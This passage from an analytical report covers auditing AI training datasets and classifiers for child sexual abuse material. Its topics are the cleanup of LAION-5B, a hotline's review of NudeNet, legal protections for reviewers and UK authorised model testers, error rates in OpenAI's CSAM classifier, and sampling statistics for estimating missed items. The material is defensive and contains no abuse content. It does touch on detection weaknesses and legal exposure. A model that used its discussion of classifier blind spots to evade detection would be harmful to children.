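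LAION withdrew its datasets on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published the report. It had learned of the findings from Bloomberg only on the 19th, and later complained that Stanford should have warned it privately so it could act sooner. Thiel confirmed to 404 Media that he had not contacted LAION beforehand. The withdrawal could not affect copies that researchers and companies had already downloaded.

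Thiel began the project expecting to find the illegal entries and have them deleted. He changed his mind because of how LAION distributes its datasets. They sit in public repositories that record every change, so deleting a few thousand links would create a public list of links to abuse images, and Thiel was unsure whether publishing such a list was legal. Even without the record, anyone with an old copy could compare it with the new one and find the deleted links. He concluded that any new version would have to leave out far more, such as all explicit images or all images of children.

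LAION took a similar approach in Re-LAION-5B, the cleaned version that it released in August 2024. It first obtained lists of hashes from the Canadian Centre and from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which runs the UK's reporting hotline, and a further list from Thiel. It compared them with the hashes it had computed in 2023, so it did not have to open any of the links:

| Source of the list | Hashes on the list | Links matched |
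|---|---|---|
| Canadian Centre | 14 million | 1,129 |
| IWF | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |
| All three, without duplicates | | 2,236 |

The number of matches depended heavily on which list LAION used. LAION was already working with the IWF when the Stanford report appeared, and with the IWF's list alone it would have removed 18 links. The Canadian list was about six times as long but produced more than 60 times as many matches. LAION does not explain the gap. Finding almost no matches against one hotline's list is therefore weak evidence that a dataset is free of abuse material.

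LAION then deleted the 2,236 links along with millions of others, to make them harder to identify. It removed every entry that had both a very high explicit score and a caption containing certain keywords, which child protection organisations had helped to choose. The main research version lost about 65 million entries in all. A second version, which LAION calls "research-safe", leaves out most explicit images and lost about 176 million. If someone compares the old dataset with the main research version, only about one in 29,000 of the deleted links will be a suspected match, and many of those no longer work.

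The extra deletions probably removed some abuse images that were on no list, though nobody knows how many. They also let people who hold an old copy of LAION-5B clean it by deleting every entry that is absent from the new version, without learning which entries were illegal. The research version lost about 1% of its data.

Hash lists of abuse images miss some pictures that harm children. While LAION was doing this work, Human Rights Watch sent it 399 links to images that showed no abuse but might reveal private information about children. LAION could confirm the privacy problem in only some of the images, but it removed all the matching links.

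### What LAION claims for the cleaned dataset

LAION describes Re-LAION-5B as free of links to suspected CSAM known to the Canadian Centre and the IWF as of July 2024. The method mostly supports this careful claim. The claim does not cover images the two hotlines had not yet found. It also does not cover altered copies of known images, because LAION matched only exact hashes of the images and, in the IWF's case, of links. LAION still recommends the dataset only for research and requires users to state their affiliation before they download it.

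LAION also calls 2,236 a "strict upper bound" on the number of links to potential CSAM known to its partners, and says that this refutes suggestions that the original dataset held many thousands. As LAION points out, many of these links were surely dead, so the number that still led to an illegal image in 2024 was probably lower. But the original dataset could easily have contained more than 2,236 abuse images, because a search for exact copies of known images misses altered copies and unknown images. Thiel had already counted 3,226 suspected entries, which is more than LAION's upper bound.

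The overlap between the lists allows a rough estimate of how many suspected links they all missed, using the method biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two separate catches. The three match counts add up to 2,861, which is 625 more than the number of different links, so about 625 links must have matched both Thiel's list and a hotline's. The hotlines' lists therefore included about 36% of Thiel's 1,714 links. If they included the same share of all the suspected links, their 1,147 matches would imply a total of about 3,150, some 900 more than LAION matched.

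This estimate is probably too low. It assumes that the lists were independent, but Thiel had relied on the Canadian Centre to confirm his findings, so an image on one list was more likely to be on the other. It also leaves out images that neither search could have detected. Of the 3,114 hashes from Thiel, 1,400 matched nothing in LAION's records. LAION does not say where those hashes came from, but if they came from images in LAION-5B, then LAION's records were incomplete and its search missed those images.

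Other developers now use Re-LAION-5B as a list of approved images. *MONET* kept only those of its LAION images that also appeared in the research-safe version, a step that removed 1.29 million. After further filtering, it borrowed Thiel's idea of searching outward and inspected the 100 nearest neighbours of a small set of explicit images. It found nothing harmful and took this as evidence that the filters had worked. This evidence is weak because Thiel's search succeeded by starting from confirmed abuse images, while *MONET* started from ordinary explicit ones and inspected a tiny part of a collection of more than 118 million.

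## Who may lawfully look: the NudeNet review and Britain's authorised testers

The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which had confirmed many of the Stanford team's findings in LAION-5B, ran its own search of another dataset, NudeNet, in 2025. NudeNet contains more than 700,000 images from social media, image hosting services and pornography sites, and researchers use it to train software that detects nudity. The Centre found nearly 680 images that it knew or suspected to be abusive. Unlike the Stanford team, it could lawfully open the images that its software matched.

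### What the Centre found

The Centre combined image-matching software with manual review. Its press release, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*, gives three counts:

- more than 120 images of victims whom the Centre knew or others had identified, including Canadian and American survivors;
- nearly 70 sexualised images of children who had not reached puberty, or appeared not to have;
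- more than 130 similar images of older children.

The first count is of images, and one child can appear in several, so there may be fewer victims. Some images showed sexual acts, but the release does not give a number. The total of 680 also includes what the Centre calls "other harmful and abusive material of minors", so some images may not be illegal in every country.

About one image in a thousand was therefore suspect, hundreds of times the rate that Amazon confirmed in its web data. NudeNet's makers went looking for nudity, which probably explains much of the difference. The true rate may be higher, because the Centre did not search for abuse images that were new to it.

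The Centre sent a removal notice to Academic Torrents, a research data-sharing site that had offered NudeNet since June 2019. The site no longer provides the images that the Centre identified, but the notice did not remove copies people had already downloaded. Without a hash list, a university that still has a copy cannot tell which files are illegal. The US defence for accidental possession covers fewer than three images, so the safest course is to delete the whole dataset.

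### Why researchers did not notice

The Centre found more than 250 academic works that had cited NudeNet, trained on it, or used a classifier trained on it. 404 Media's *AI Dataset for Detecting Nudity Contained Child Sexual Abuse Images* also reported this figure. Of the 50 works the Centre checked, 13 had used the dataset and 29 had relied on the classifier, which researchers can run without downloading any training images. If those 50 are typical, only about 65 of the 250 works involved the images.

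Even researchers who downloaded the dataset had little reason to look through it. Someone who opened 1,000 images at random would have had a 38% chance of seeing none of the 680, and an 84% chance of seeing none of the 120 that showed known victims.

A researcher who saw one of these images might not have recognised it. A 16-year-old can look like an adult, especially in a folder of legal pornography, and few people outside child protection would know a victim's face. Software was not much help either, because academics cannot usually obtain hash lists and a nudity filter is useless on a dataset of nude images. Thorn's *Safety by Design one year of progress* warns that generic filters for adult content may also miss signs specific to child abuse in other training data.

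The Centre recommends that anyone who distributes a dataset give users a way to report illegal images, and that university ethics boards ask where training data came from. Lloyd Richardson, its director of technology, called the presence of known abuse images in such datasets "largely preventable". That is fair for images already on a hash list when someone assembled the dataset. But the Centre may have added some of the 680 images to its list after 2019, and only repeated checks would have found those.

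### What lets a hotline look

The Canadian Centre, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) and NCMEC do similar work under different legal protections.

Canada has the broadest exception. Its Criminal Code protects a person whose act has a legitimate purpose related to the administration of justice, science, medicine, education or art, and does not pose an undue risk of harm to children. Federal regulations also require internet companies to report web addresses where abuse material may be available to the Centre. The exception for science might also cover a university auditor, but the auditor could not be sure until a court ruled on it.

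In English law, downloading an abuse image counts as making one. A person charged with making an image can argue that doing so was necessary to prevent, detect or investigate crime. Prosecutors and police chiefs have signed a memorandum on how they will treat people who handle images for this purpose, and it recognises the IWF's role. Academics are in a weaker position. In *Atkins v DPP* (2000), the High Court accepted that genuine research could be a legitimate reason for possessing an image, but it told courts to be sceptical of such claims, and this defence does not apply to making an image.

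In the US, Section 2258D of Title 18 protects NCMEC and its staff from most lawsuits and criminal charges over their work on the CyberTipline and on identifying victims. The protection does not cover intentional misconduct or recklessness. In return, NCMEC must give as few employees as possible access to the images.

These protections let the three bodies look at material that reaches them but give them no power to demand a private company's training data. The Canadian Centre could review NudeNet because anyone could download it.

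Hotlines also have limited capacity. In 2025 the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) confirmed 311,610 reports of abuse material or links to it. The number of images was larger, because each report is a web page that may hold many of them, but Amazon's scan alone produced 1.1 million matches that year. A hotline could not take on many audits with thresholds as loose as Amazon's. The IWF's ordinary work is also growing. Its *IWF urges EU action as more AI child sexual abuse images found* (2026) reports more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

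An automatic check can spare reviewers from looking at known abuse images. The UK Government factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) describes a tool that border officers use on travellers' phones. In about 15 seconds, it compares the files with a police database of millions of known abuse images and videos, and it alerts the officer to a match without showing the picture. A similar service could identify files for a developer to delete.

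### Britain's authorised testers

Hotlines examine images that already exist, but a successful test of whether an AI model can produce abuse images creates a new illegal image. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, most companies have therefore relied on "indirect and imperfect methods".

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* allows ministers to create a defence for testers they authorise. The power in the original Bill covered only testing technologies for CSAM. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, the minister Hanson (2025) explained that the government extended the power in November 2025 to extreme pornography, intimate images made or shared without consent, and other forms of child abuse such as advice on grooming.

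The Act does not name the testers or limit them to particular kinds of organisation. The UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) mentions AI developers and charities such as the IWF, and AISI expects "a small number" of organisations. The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* says ministers could also authorise civil servants. Parliament must approve the regulations that set up the scheme, but it will not vote on individual testers.

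An authorised tester could have a defence for acts done "in the course of, or in connection with" testing whether a technology can create prohibited material, or investigating whether someone built or adapted it to do so. The defence could cover making, possessing and sharing abuse images, as well as possessing a model built to generate them. The Act makes possessing such a model a separate offence, but that offence had not come into force by August 2026.

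In Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), Hanson, a minister, told the House of Lords that testing would be subject to "rigorous oversight and strict mandatory operational safeguards". The Act permits, but does not require, the regulations to provide for conditions on testers, the suspension or withdrawal of an authorisation, and fines for breaking the rules. AISI and the Home Office are to work out the conditions with outside experts, including how to prevent leaks and protect the researchers' wellbeing.

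The power to make these regulations came into force on 29 June 2026, but ministers do not appear to have used it yet. Until they do, a company that deliberately generates an abuse image to test its model risks prosecution.

Some campaigners, including Rani Govender of the children's charity NSPCC, wanted the government to require testing as well as allow it (Digital Watch, *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*, 2025). An amendment in the UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* papers would have required providers to assess whether people could use their models to create abuse images. Without such a requirement, a developer that expects an embarrassing result can choose not to apply for authorisation.

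### Models or datasets?

The British defence probably does not cover an ordinary audit of training data. The Act refers to testing technology to find out whether it can create prohibited material. An auditor who screens a web scrape is checking whether it already contains illegal files, and there may not yet be a model to test. The government's factsheet gives the example of possessing an image generator to test what it can do and does not mention datasets.

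There may be a narrow exception when an authorised tester suspects that someone adapted a model to produce abuse images. The pictures used to adapt it would be good evidence, and examining them could count as an act "in connection with" the investigation. Ministers could make this clear in the regulations, but they would probably need a new Act to cover routine screening.

The defence also offers little protection to people who need real abuse images to test a detection tool. Such a tool does not create images, so testing it falls outside the definition.

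Testing a model also cannot replace auditing its training data. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) explains that a model which has learned about children and about sexual activity can combine the two. A model may therefore produce an abuse image without having trained on one. It may also refuse to produce such images despite having trained on many, because its developer may have added the refusals later.

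### Proposals in the United States

US law has no equivalent defence for testers. Riana Pfefferkorn, who wrote to NCMEC about Amazon's reports, has urged Congress to protect developers who test their models in good faith. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre and colleagues, 2024) proposed that AI companies promise not to sue or ban independent researchers who test their products. Such promises would help many kinds of research, but a company cannot exempt anyone from criminal law.

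The American bill that Senators Cornyn and Kim introduced in 2025 would instead protect developers who screen their datasets. The British defence is more useful to someone testing a model. Neither would let an independent auditor keep abuse images to measure how many a detector misses.

The 2024 Act that raised the fines for failing to report may be a better starting point. It protects contractors that NCMEC hires to support its work, if they store the material securely and limit access to it. Congress could extend this protection to auditors approved by NCMEC. NCMEC would then control who held the images, and the auditors would not have to wait for a prosecution to find out whether they had a defence.

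### Relying on a few reviewers

In its 2026 report, the IWF offered to do more of this work itself by providing "a robust and independent auditing function" at every stage of an AI model's development, before and after launch. The IWF says it has legal permission to keep abuse images as well as view them, so a developer could send it a classifier, and the IWF could run the classifier on its archive and return only the error rates.

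Experienced reviewers also know things that an outside auditor could not easily learn. The IWF says its analysts can often identify an AI-generated image only because they recognise the child and know that the event never happened. Restricting the work to a few bodies also limits how many copies of the images are made and how many people have to see them.

However, the main reviewers are not entirely independent. The IWF charges membership fees, and its members include AI developers. Thorn sells AI developers dataset screening and tests of their models, and in December 2025 it published a safety protocol for the industry, written with AISI (Thorn, 2025). A reviewer that depends on developers for income may hesitate to publish a damaging result. The Canadian Centre's interest is different: it campaigns for AI regulation, and a high count helps its case. There is no sign that any of this has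 distorted a finding, but an auditor's report should disclose who paid for the review and whether the reviewer was free to publish.

Outsiders would also find it hard to check the reviewers' conclusions. The Canadian Centre has not published how many matches it rejected in NudeNet, or how many of the 680 images it had confirmed rather than only suspected, and other researchers cannot inspect the images to find out. The choice of reviewer can also make a large difference. The Canadian Centre's hash list matched far more links in LAION-5B than the IWF's did.

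A second hotline could provide some of the missing scrutiny by judging a sample of the same images without knowing the first hotline's answers. The two could then publish how often they agreed. The sample should include images that the first hotline had rejected, or the comparison would reveal only false alarms. Frequent disagreement would show that the count was unreliable, though agreement would not prove that both were right, since they may share training and definitions.

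Relying on a few bodies also concentrates the harm of viewing abuse material on their staff, and the material is getting worse. In 2025 the IWF placed 65% of AI-generated abuse videos in its most severe category, compared with 43% of other criminal videos. Testing models adds to what staff may have to view, because each successful test produces a new image that somebody may have to judge. Testers could score the images with a classifier and have people view only a sample, but they would first need to know how often the classifier is wrong.

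## OpenAI's classifier for unknown abuse images

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier that scores how likely an image is to be CSAM, even if the image is on no hash list. Vetted organisations can use it for free. OpenAI (2026) also published a model card, a document that explains how a developer built a model, what it is for and how well it performs. ROOST, which makes free online-safety software and worked with OpenAI on the launch, says in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) that this is the first model card for a CSAM classifier.

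Offenders keep producing new abuse images by extorting them from children or generating them with AI. These images cannot match any existing hash, but a classifier can flag them because they resemble abuse images it was trained on.

### Training on images the developer cannot freely hold

To train a classifier, a developer gives it many labelled images and adjusts it until its scores agree with the labels. *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to build one for CSAM. A developer can train it on images that a hotline has confirmed as CSAM, or avoid using abuse images by combining a nudity detector with a model that estimates age.

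The second method is easier to carry out lawfully, but it misses abuse images in which the child's face is hidden or the nudity is not explicit. It also misses any image that either of its two detectors misses. The best detector of children in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) found 94% of them. If a nudity detector found 90% of nude images and its errors were independent, the pair would flag about 85% of nude images of children.

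OpenAI trained and tested its classifier on real abuse images, using data from past cases that NCMEC gave it controlled access to, according to Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*. But the US ban on testing models with CSAM covers even simulated images, as OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) notes, so a developer with too few AI-generated examples can't produce its own.

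Old case files also contain many copies of the same pictures. If a developer splits such a collection at random, some test images will be copies of training images, and measured recall will be higher than the classifier's recall on new images, which it was built to find. The model card lists deduplication as part of preparing the data, but removing copies may not be enough, because different photos from one series can show the same child in the same room. The safest approach is to put each series entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set.

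The results also depend on what counts as CSAM. The card defines its categories and describes a main score for CSAM, a signal that the image may be AI-generated, and internal signals for severe types of abuse. An auditor has to check that these definitions fit the law that applies to the dataset. English and US law differ on drawings, so the same classifier can have a different recall in each country.

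### The published results

OpenAI tested the classifier offline, on labelled images kept out of training, and online, on images users uploaded. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) gives the partner results and the comparison with OpenAI's earlier tool, and Rodriguez and colleagues give the recall for racial groups.

| Result | Setting |
|---|---|
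| 48% fewer images flagged, for about the same number of abusive ones | User uploads, compared with OpenAI's existing tool |
| Flags about twice as likely to be correct | The same comparison |
| 72% of high-confidence flags confirmed as new CSAM | fal, which hosts image generators |
| One in four flagged cases led to a ban | invideo AI, a video-making service |
| 90% of cases detected | SafetyKit, on drawings and animations that sexualise children |
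| 61.3% of abusive images flagged | Test images tagged as Black |
| 84.5–90.3% of abusive images flagged | Test images tagged as other reported racial groups |

The first two rows are the same result expressed in two ways. Suppose the old tool flagged 1,000 images, of which 200 were abusive. The new one would flag 520 and find the same 200, so its precision would rise from 20% to 38%. Whatever the starting precision, finding the same number of abusive images among 48% fewer flags multiplies it by 1 ÷ 0.52, or about 1.9. Reviewers would have about half as much work, but the precision itself can't be calculated from this comparison. It could have risen from 5% to 10% or from 40% to 77%.

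The partners each measured something different. The figure from fal roughly measures precision, but only for the highest-scoring images. It may be slightly too low, because some of the other 28% could have been known abuse images. The figure from invideo AI depends on its rules for banning users as well as on the classifier. SafetyKit's 90% is recall, so SafetyKit must have started with a set of known cases. If other software had found those cases, they may have been easier than average to detect.

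### Why online tests cannot measure recall

In 2025 OpenAI wrote that its experts review content only when a classifier flags possible abuse. Because the reviewers see all the flagged images or a random sample of them, they can measure precision by counting how many are abusive. They cannot measure recall, because nobody looks for abusive images the classifier missed.

Comparing two classifiers on the same uploads gives a little more information. Let N be the unknown number of abusive images, and let A and B be the numbers that the old and new tools find. Then

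new recall ÷ old recall = (B/N) ÷ (A/N) = B/A

The two tools found about the same number of abuse images in these uploads, so their recall was about equal, whatever the total number was. Because that total is unknown, recall could have been 90% for both or 40% for both.

OpenAI could also estimate the total number of abusive images by counting how many both tools had found and applying the fish-counting method that gave a rough figure for LAION-5B. If each tool found 200 and they had 180 in common, the estimated total would be 200 × 200 ÷ 180, or about 222, and each tool's estimated recall would be 90%. If both tools tended to miss the same images, the estimated total would be too low and the estimated recall too high. That is a real possibility, since OpenAI was using Thorn's classifier on uploads in 2025, and Thorn also trains on material from NCMEC.

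The offline test can measure recall because every image in it is labeled, but those images come from past cases. Its precision is of little use elsewhere, because a test set usually contains a far larger share of abuse images than real uploads do. ROOST notes that the card explains this difference. An auditor who combines the offline recall with the online precision is using results from two different collections of images.

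### What an average recall hides

The classifier missed 38.7% of the abusive test images tagged as Black, 2.5 to 4 times the rate for the other groups (9.7% to 15.5%). This gap of at least 23 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if only 100 of the abusive test images had been tagged as Black, the margin of error on their miss rate would have been about 10 percentage points.

An average recall depends on how many images from each group are in the test set. The table below uses 61.3% for images of Black children and 87.4%, the middle of the reported range, for all others:

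| Share of abuse images that show Black children | Average recall | Share of missed images that show Black children |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 25% |
| 30% | 80% | 57% |
| 50% | 74% | 75% |

Suppose a developer's test set is like the first row, so its model card gives a recall of 85%. An auditor then runs the classifier on a dataset with 1,000 abuse images, half of which show Black children. The classifier finds 307 of the images that show Black children and 437 of the others, for a total of 744. The auditor divides 744 by 0.85, concludes that the dataset held about 875 abuse images, and reports that about 131 remain. In fact 256 remain, and about three-quarters of them show Black children.

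The auditor could correct the estimate with separate recall figures for each group. An authorised reviewer would tag the confirmed images by group, and the auditor would divide each count by that group's recall (307 by 0.613 and 437 by 0.874). Each gives about 500, for a correct total of 1,000. If nobody can tag the images, the auditor could use the lowest recall for all of them. That gives a total of about 1,214 and a residual of about 470, which is too high but safer for claiming an upper limit on how many images remain.

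Both corrections assume that recall within each group is the same in the dataset as in the test, which may not be true. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that US racial categories do not measure physical appearance, and a web scrape contains pictures of children from all over the world. Recall can also vary with age. ROOST says the card reports weaker performance on images of the youngest children, so a classifier could have similar recall for every racial group and still miss many images of infants.

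The cause of the racial gap is not known. The training data may have included too few images of Black children, or the images in that part of the test may have been harder to classify for some other reason. Whatever the cause, a developer that only deletes flagged images could lower the threshold and would probably catch more abuse images in every group.

### The debate over publishing error rates

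Seven months before the card appeared, François and colleagues argued that every child-safety classifier should have one. They wrote that fewer than five commercial classifiers could detect new CSAM, and that Thorn's and Google's made up the overwhelming majority of those that platforms said they had bought. An engineer choosing between them usually could not find out how many AI-generated images each missed, or whether it worked equally well on different skin tones. Some organisations gave up on the tools because they could not evaluate them.

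Rodriguez and colleagues name fear of criticism and legal liability as a major reason vendors stay silent. A victim's lawyer could quote a published recall of 61.3% as evidence that a company knew its tool was failing some children. But keeping the number private would not change what the company knew, and a court might order it to hand over its internal tests. Publishing the number also lets customers add other safeguards where the tool is weak. The fear is still understandable, because the first company to publish is the only one whose failures anyone can quote, a problem François and colleagues call a "tragedy of first movers".

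Another objection is that publishing error rates could help offenders avoid detection. François and colleagues reply that offenders find weaknesses anyway and that platforms should not rely on a single defence. A developer can also limit the detail in a card. It can report average recall, which is of little practical use to an offender, and leave out any list of alterations that defeat the classifier, which could be very useful.

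Other vendors publish some information about how their tools work. Thorn's *Introducing Safer Predict* says that its image and video classifiers are trained on confirmed CSAM from NCMEC and other partners, and contrasts them with tools that combine age recognition and adult pornography. Hive's *CSAM Detection* describes a classifier, offered with Thorn, that converts each image or video into an embedding, permanently deletes the original, and returns scores from 0 to 1. According to OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, Google's tool ranks images by how urgently someone should review them. An auditor also needs error rates, because the share of images scored 0.9 that are abusive depends on the dataset and is not necessarily 90%.

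Rodriguez and colleagues think other classifiers probably have similar racial gaps, since researchers have found them in other image filters. That is reasonable, but without published results nobody can tell whether OpenAI's tool is better or worse than the rest. They praise the card and also draw attention to the classifier's worst result, but they have a stake in the issue. François, one of the authors, is the founding president of ROOST, which has built OpenAI's classifier into its own software.

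Figures from different companies would still be hard to compare if each company used its own test set. François and colleagues propose that a trusted body such as NCMEC or the Internet Watch Foundation run every developer's model on one secure collection of confirmed images and report error rates by type of image and group of children. In its card, OpenAI also calls for shared, independent tests. ROOST has begun a study of the accuracy of existing tools under Rebecca Portnoff, who co-wrote the Carnegie Mellon and Thorn paper on legal access to CSAM.

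The choice of host would matter because NCMEC supplied training material for both OpenAI's and Thorn's classifiers, so a test on its images might favour them over tools trained elsewhere. Rodriguez and colleagues say classifiers trained on the UK's national police database probably perform quite differently. A fair comparison would need images from several sources, and the host would have to exclude any that a participating developer had used for training.

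### From uploads to web scrapes

OpenAI compared its two tools on user uploads, so an auditor of training data cannot assume that the results would be the same for a web scrape. One reason is that the prevalence of abuse images may differ. OpenAI has reported that some people deliberately upload abuse images to an AI service, for example to ask for a description of them. Amazon confirmed no more than a few abuse images per million in web data.

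If recall and the false positive rate stay the same, the ratio of correct flags to false ones falls almost in proportion to prevalence. At fal, that ratio was about 72 to 28, or 2.6 to 1. If abuse images were 100 times rarer in a web scrape than among the images fal checked, the ratio would be about 0.026 to 1, and precision would be 2.5%. If they were 1,000 times rarer, precision would be about 0.3%. The real difference in prevalence is unknown, but most flags in a web scrape could easily be wrong.

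The false positive rate may change too, because a scrape contains different harmless images. Legal pornography is likely to be a particular problem, since some adults look young. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one in 10,000 ordinary images but one in 100 legal pornographic ones. If 3% of a billion harmless images were explicit, the share LAION found in its dataset, the classifier would wrongly flag about 397,000 images, 300,000 of them pornographic. If only 0.1% were explicit, it would wrongly flag about 110,000.

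Reviewers also have less context for a scraped image than for an upload. They may be able to see the conversation and account history behind an upload, but for a scraped image they may have only a caption and a web address, or neither if the developer has not kept them. They may therefore be unable to judge an image in a dataset that they could have judged as an upload.

Recall may also differ, since the images in a scrape may not resemble those in NCMEC's past cases. ROOST notes that OpenAI has not tested the classifier on video, so the published results do not directly support using it on video frames in a training set.

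An auditor could estimate the classifier's recall on the dataset by testing it on images that hash matching has already found there. An authorised body would confirm the matches, run the classifier on them, and tell the auditor what share it flagged. With 4,376 images, the number Amazon confirmed, the margin of error would be about one percentage point. But if the images came from NCMEC's cases, the classifier may have trained on them, which would make its recall look too high. Images known only to another hotline would make a better test. Even then, the result would apply only to known images, and new ones might be harder to detect.

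Some auditors may not be able to use the classifier. ROOST says OpenAI will approve only organisations that have a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. This rule is sensible for a platform that checks uploads, but someone auditing a billion scraped images would need about 1,100 hours to review the 397,000 false flags in the example above, at ten seconds each. A university researcher would also first need a partner who may lawfully look at the images.

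## Sampling what a filter left behind: a court's test for unseen documents

The people who check OpenAI's classifier see only the images it flags, so they cannot count the ones it misses. American lawyers have the same problem in lawsuits, where each side must give the other the relevant documents it holds. A large company may have millions of emails, so it often uses software to predict which are relevant. Nobody reads the emails that the software discards, and the other side never sees them.

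To check the software, lawyers can run an elusion test, in which someone reads a random sample of the discarded documents and counts the relevant ones. In 2018 a federal court ordered a more thorough version that also checks the human reviewers. Sampling works well when a few percent of the documents are relevant, but not when the material sought is as rare as abuse images in a web scrape.

### The Broiler Chicken protocol

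The order came in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018), a case in the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois in which buyers accused chicken producers of fixing prices. Maura Grossman, a lawyer who also does research on document search, signed it as special master, a specialist who helps the court with technical disputes. Once a company believes it has found substantially all the relevant documents, it must test its work in five steps:

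1. Divide the documents into three groups: those the company marked relevant, those a human reviewer marked irrelevant, and those the software discarded unread.
2. Draw 500 documents at random from the first group, 500 from the second and 2,000 from the third.
3. Mix the 3,000 documents and remove any sign of which group each came from.
4. Have a lawyer who knows the case judge every document in the mixture.
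5. Use the results to estimate how many relevant documents each group holds, and calculate recall.

A company that uses no software has only the first two groups, and draws 500 and 2,500 documents from them.

Suppose a company has a million documents and the lawyer's judgments come out like this:

| Group | Documents | Sample | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked relevant | 100,000 | 500 | 450 | 90,000 |
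| Marked irrelevant | 150,000 | 500 | 50 | 15,000 |
| Discarded unread | 750,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 15,000 |

recall = 90,000 ÷ (90,000 + 15,000 + 15,000) = 75%

The margin of error is about four percentage points. Only 2% of the discarded documents were relevant, but there were so many discarded documents that these made up an eighth of all relevant documents. Human reviewers read and wrongly rejected another eighth. An elusion test on the discarded group alone would not have counted those mistakes and would have given a recall of 86%.

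The lawyer must not know which group a document came from, because knowing could sway the judgment. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (Grossman and Cormack, 2021) compares reviewers who do know with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from people who knew the answer. An auditor could apply the same rule to abuse images by sending a hotline a single batch that mixes flagged and unflagged ones.

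The order describes a recall of 70% to 80% as consistent with a good review, but it sets no pass mark. The company must also give the other side any missed documents found in the sample, unless they are legally privileged. The two sides then discuss whether those documents contain anything new. If the review still seems to have missed many important documents, the company continues it and repeats the test.

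A dataset auditor cannot hand over missed abuse images for the other side to judge, so an authorised reviewer would have to describe them. Missed items also matter more in a dataset audit than in a lawsuit. *Probably Reasonable Search in eDiscovery* (2022) argues that the documents a search misses rarely contain significant information absent from those it finds. This duplication is reassuring in a lawsuit, but it is a problem for a developer trying to remove dangerous knowledge from a dataset, because the copies that remain may contain everything the deleted ones did.

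The court's test covers only documents that entered the review. It treats that collection as complete, so a relevant email that a keyword search had already excluded does not count as missed. Grossman and Cormack show that if keyword search keeps 70% of the relevant documents, software keeps 80% of those, and human review keeps 75% of what is left, only 42% of the relevant documents remain. Dead links in LAION-5B left a similar gap in the Stanford audit.

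### When the sample finds nothing

The court's method breaks down when relevant items are very rare. In the earlier example of a billion items, a classifier flags 940 of the 1,000 hazardous ones along with about a million harmless ones. A sample of 500 flagged items would probably contain no hazardous ones, and a sample of 2,000 unflagged items would almost certainly contain none. Estimated recall would then be 0 ÷ 0. If the flagged sample included one hazardous item, estimated recall would be 100%. Webber (2012) warned in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* that small samples can create this "misleading impression of perfect recall".

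A sample with no hits does set an upper limit on what remains. If a share p of the items is hazardous, the chance that n random items include none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a billion unflagged items it gives these limits:

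| Random items examined, with no hits | Hazardous items that could remain | Review time at ten seconds an item |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 300,000 | 28 hours |
| 1 million | 3,000 | 2,800 hours |
| 30 million | 100 | 83,000 hours |

A single hit among the 10,000 would raise the first limit to about 470,000.

Sample sizes that suit lawsuits are far too small for auditing training datasets. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" in legal work on samples of 2,399 documents, which are large enough to estimate the elusion rate to within two percentage points. For a billion unseen items, that margin is 20 million items. Even if the sample contained no hazardous items, 1.25 million could remain in the billion.

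The 3,226 suspected entries in LAION-5B are about one in every 1.8 million. At that rate, a reviewer would have to examine about 5.4 million random images for a 95% chance of finding even one, which would take around 15,000 hours. If there were five times as many such entries, the reviewer would still have to examine 1.1 million images.

As the earlier example showed, an elusion rate can be low simply because the material is rare. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), a paper on checking the answers of AI models, gives a formula that connects the rate to recall:

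elusion rate = prevalence × (1 − recall) ÷ (1 − share flagged)

If one item in a million was hazardous before filtering, finding no hits in a sample of three million unflagged items would show only that the elusion rate was at most about one in a million, which is what it would be if the filter had caught nothing. To show that recall was at least 90%, the auditor would need a sample of about 30 million with no hits.

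*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that no method can do much better without extra assumptions. Suppose an auditor examines T of N unflagged items and finds them all harmless. If someone had hidden m hazardous items at random among the N, the auditor's chance of finding any of them would have been at most mT/N. Unless T is close to N/m, the auditor will often see the same thing whether or not the hidden items are there.

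To rule out 1,000 missed items in a billion, with a 5% risk of error in each direction, any method must examine at least 900,000 items on average when the dataset is clean. A simple random sample needs about three million. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also prove that reviewing flagged items, however many, cannot establish a useful upper limit on how many items the filter missed. An auditor who wants to examine fewer items must therefore assume something about the missed ones.

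### Sampling near the threshold

An auditor who assumes that most missed items scored just below the classifier's threshold can use stratified sampling. The auditor divides the unflagged items into groups by score, samples the high-scoring groups more heavily, and weights each group's result by its size.

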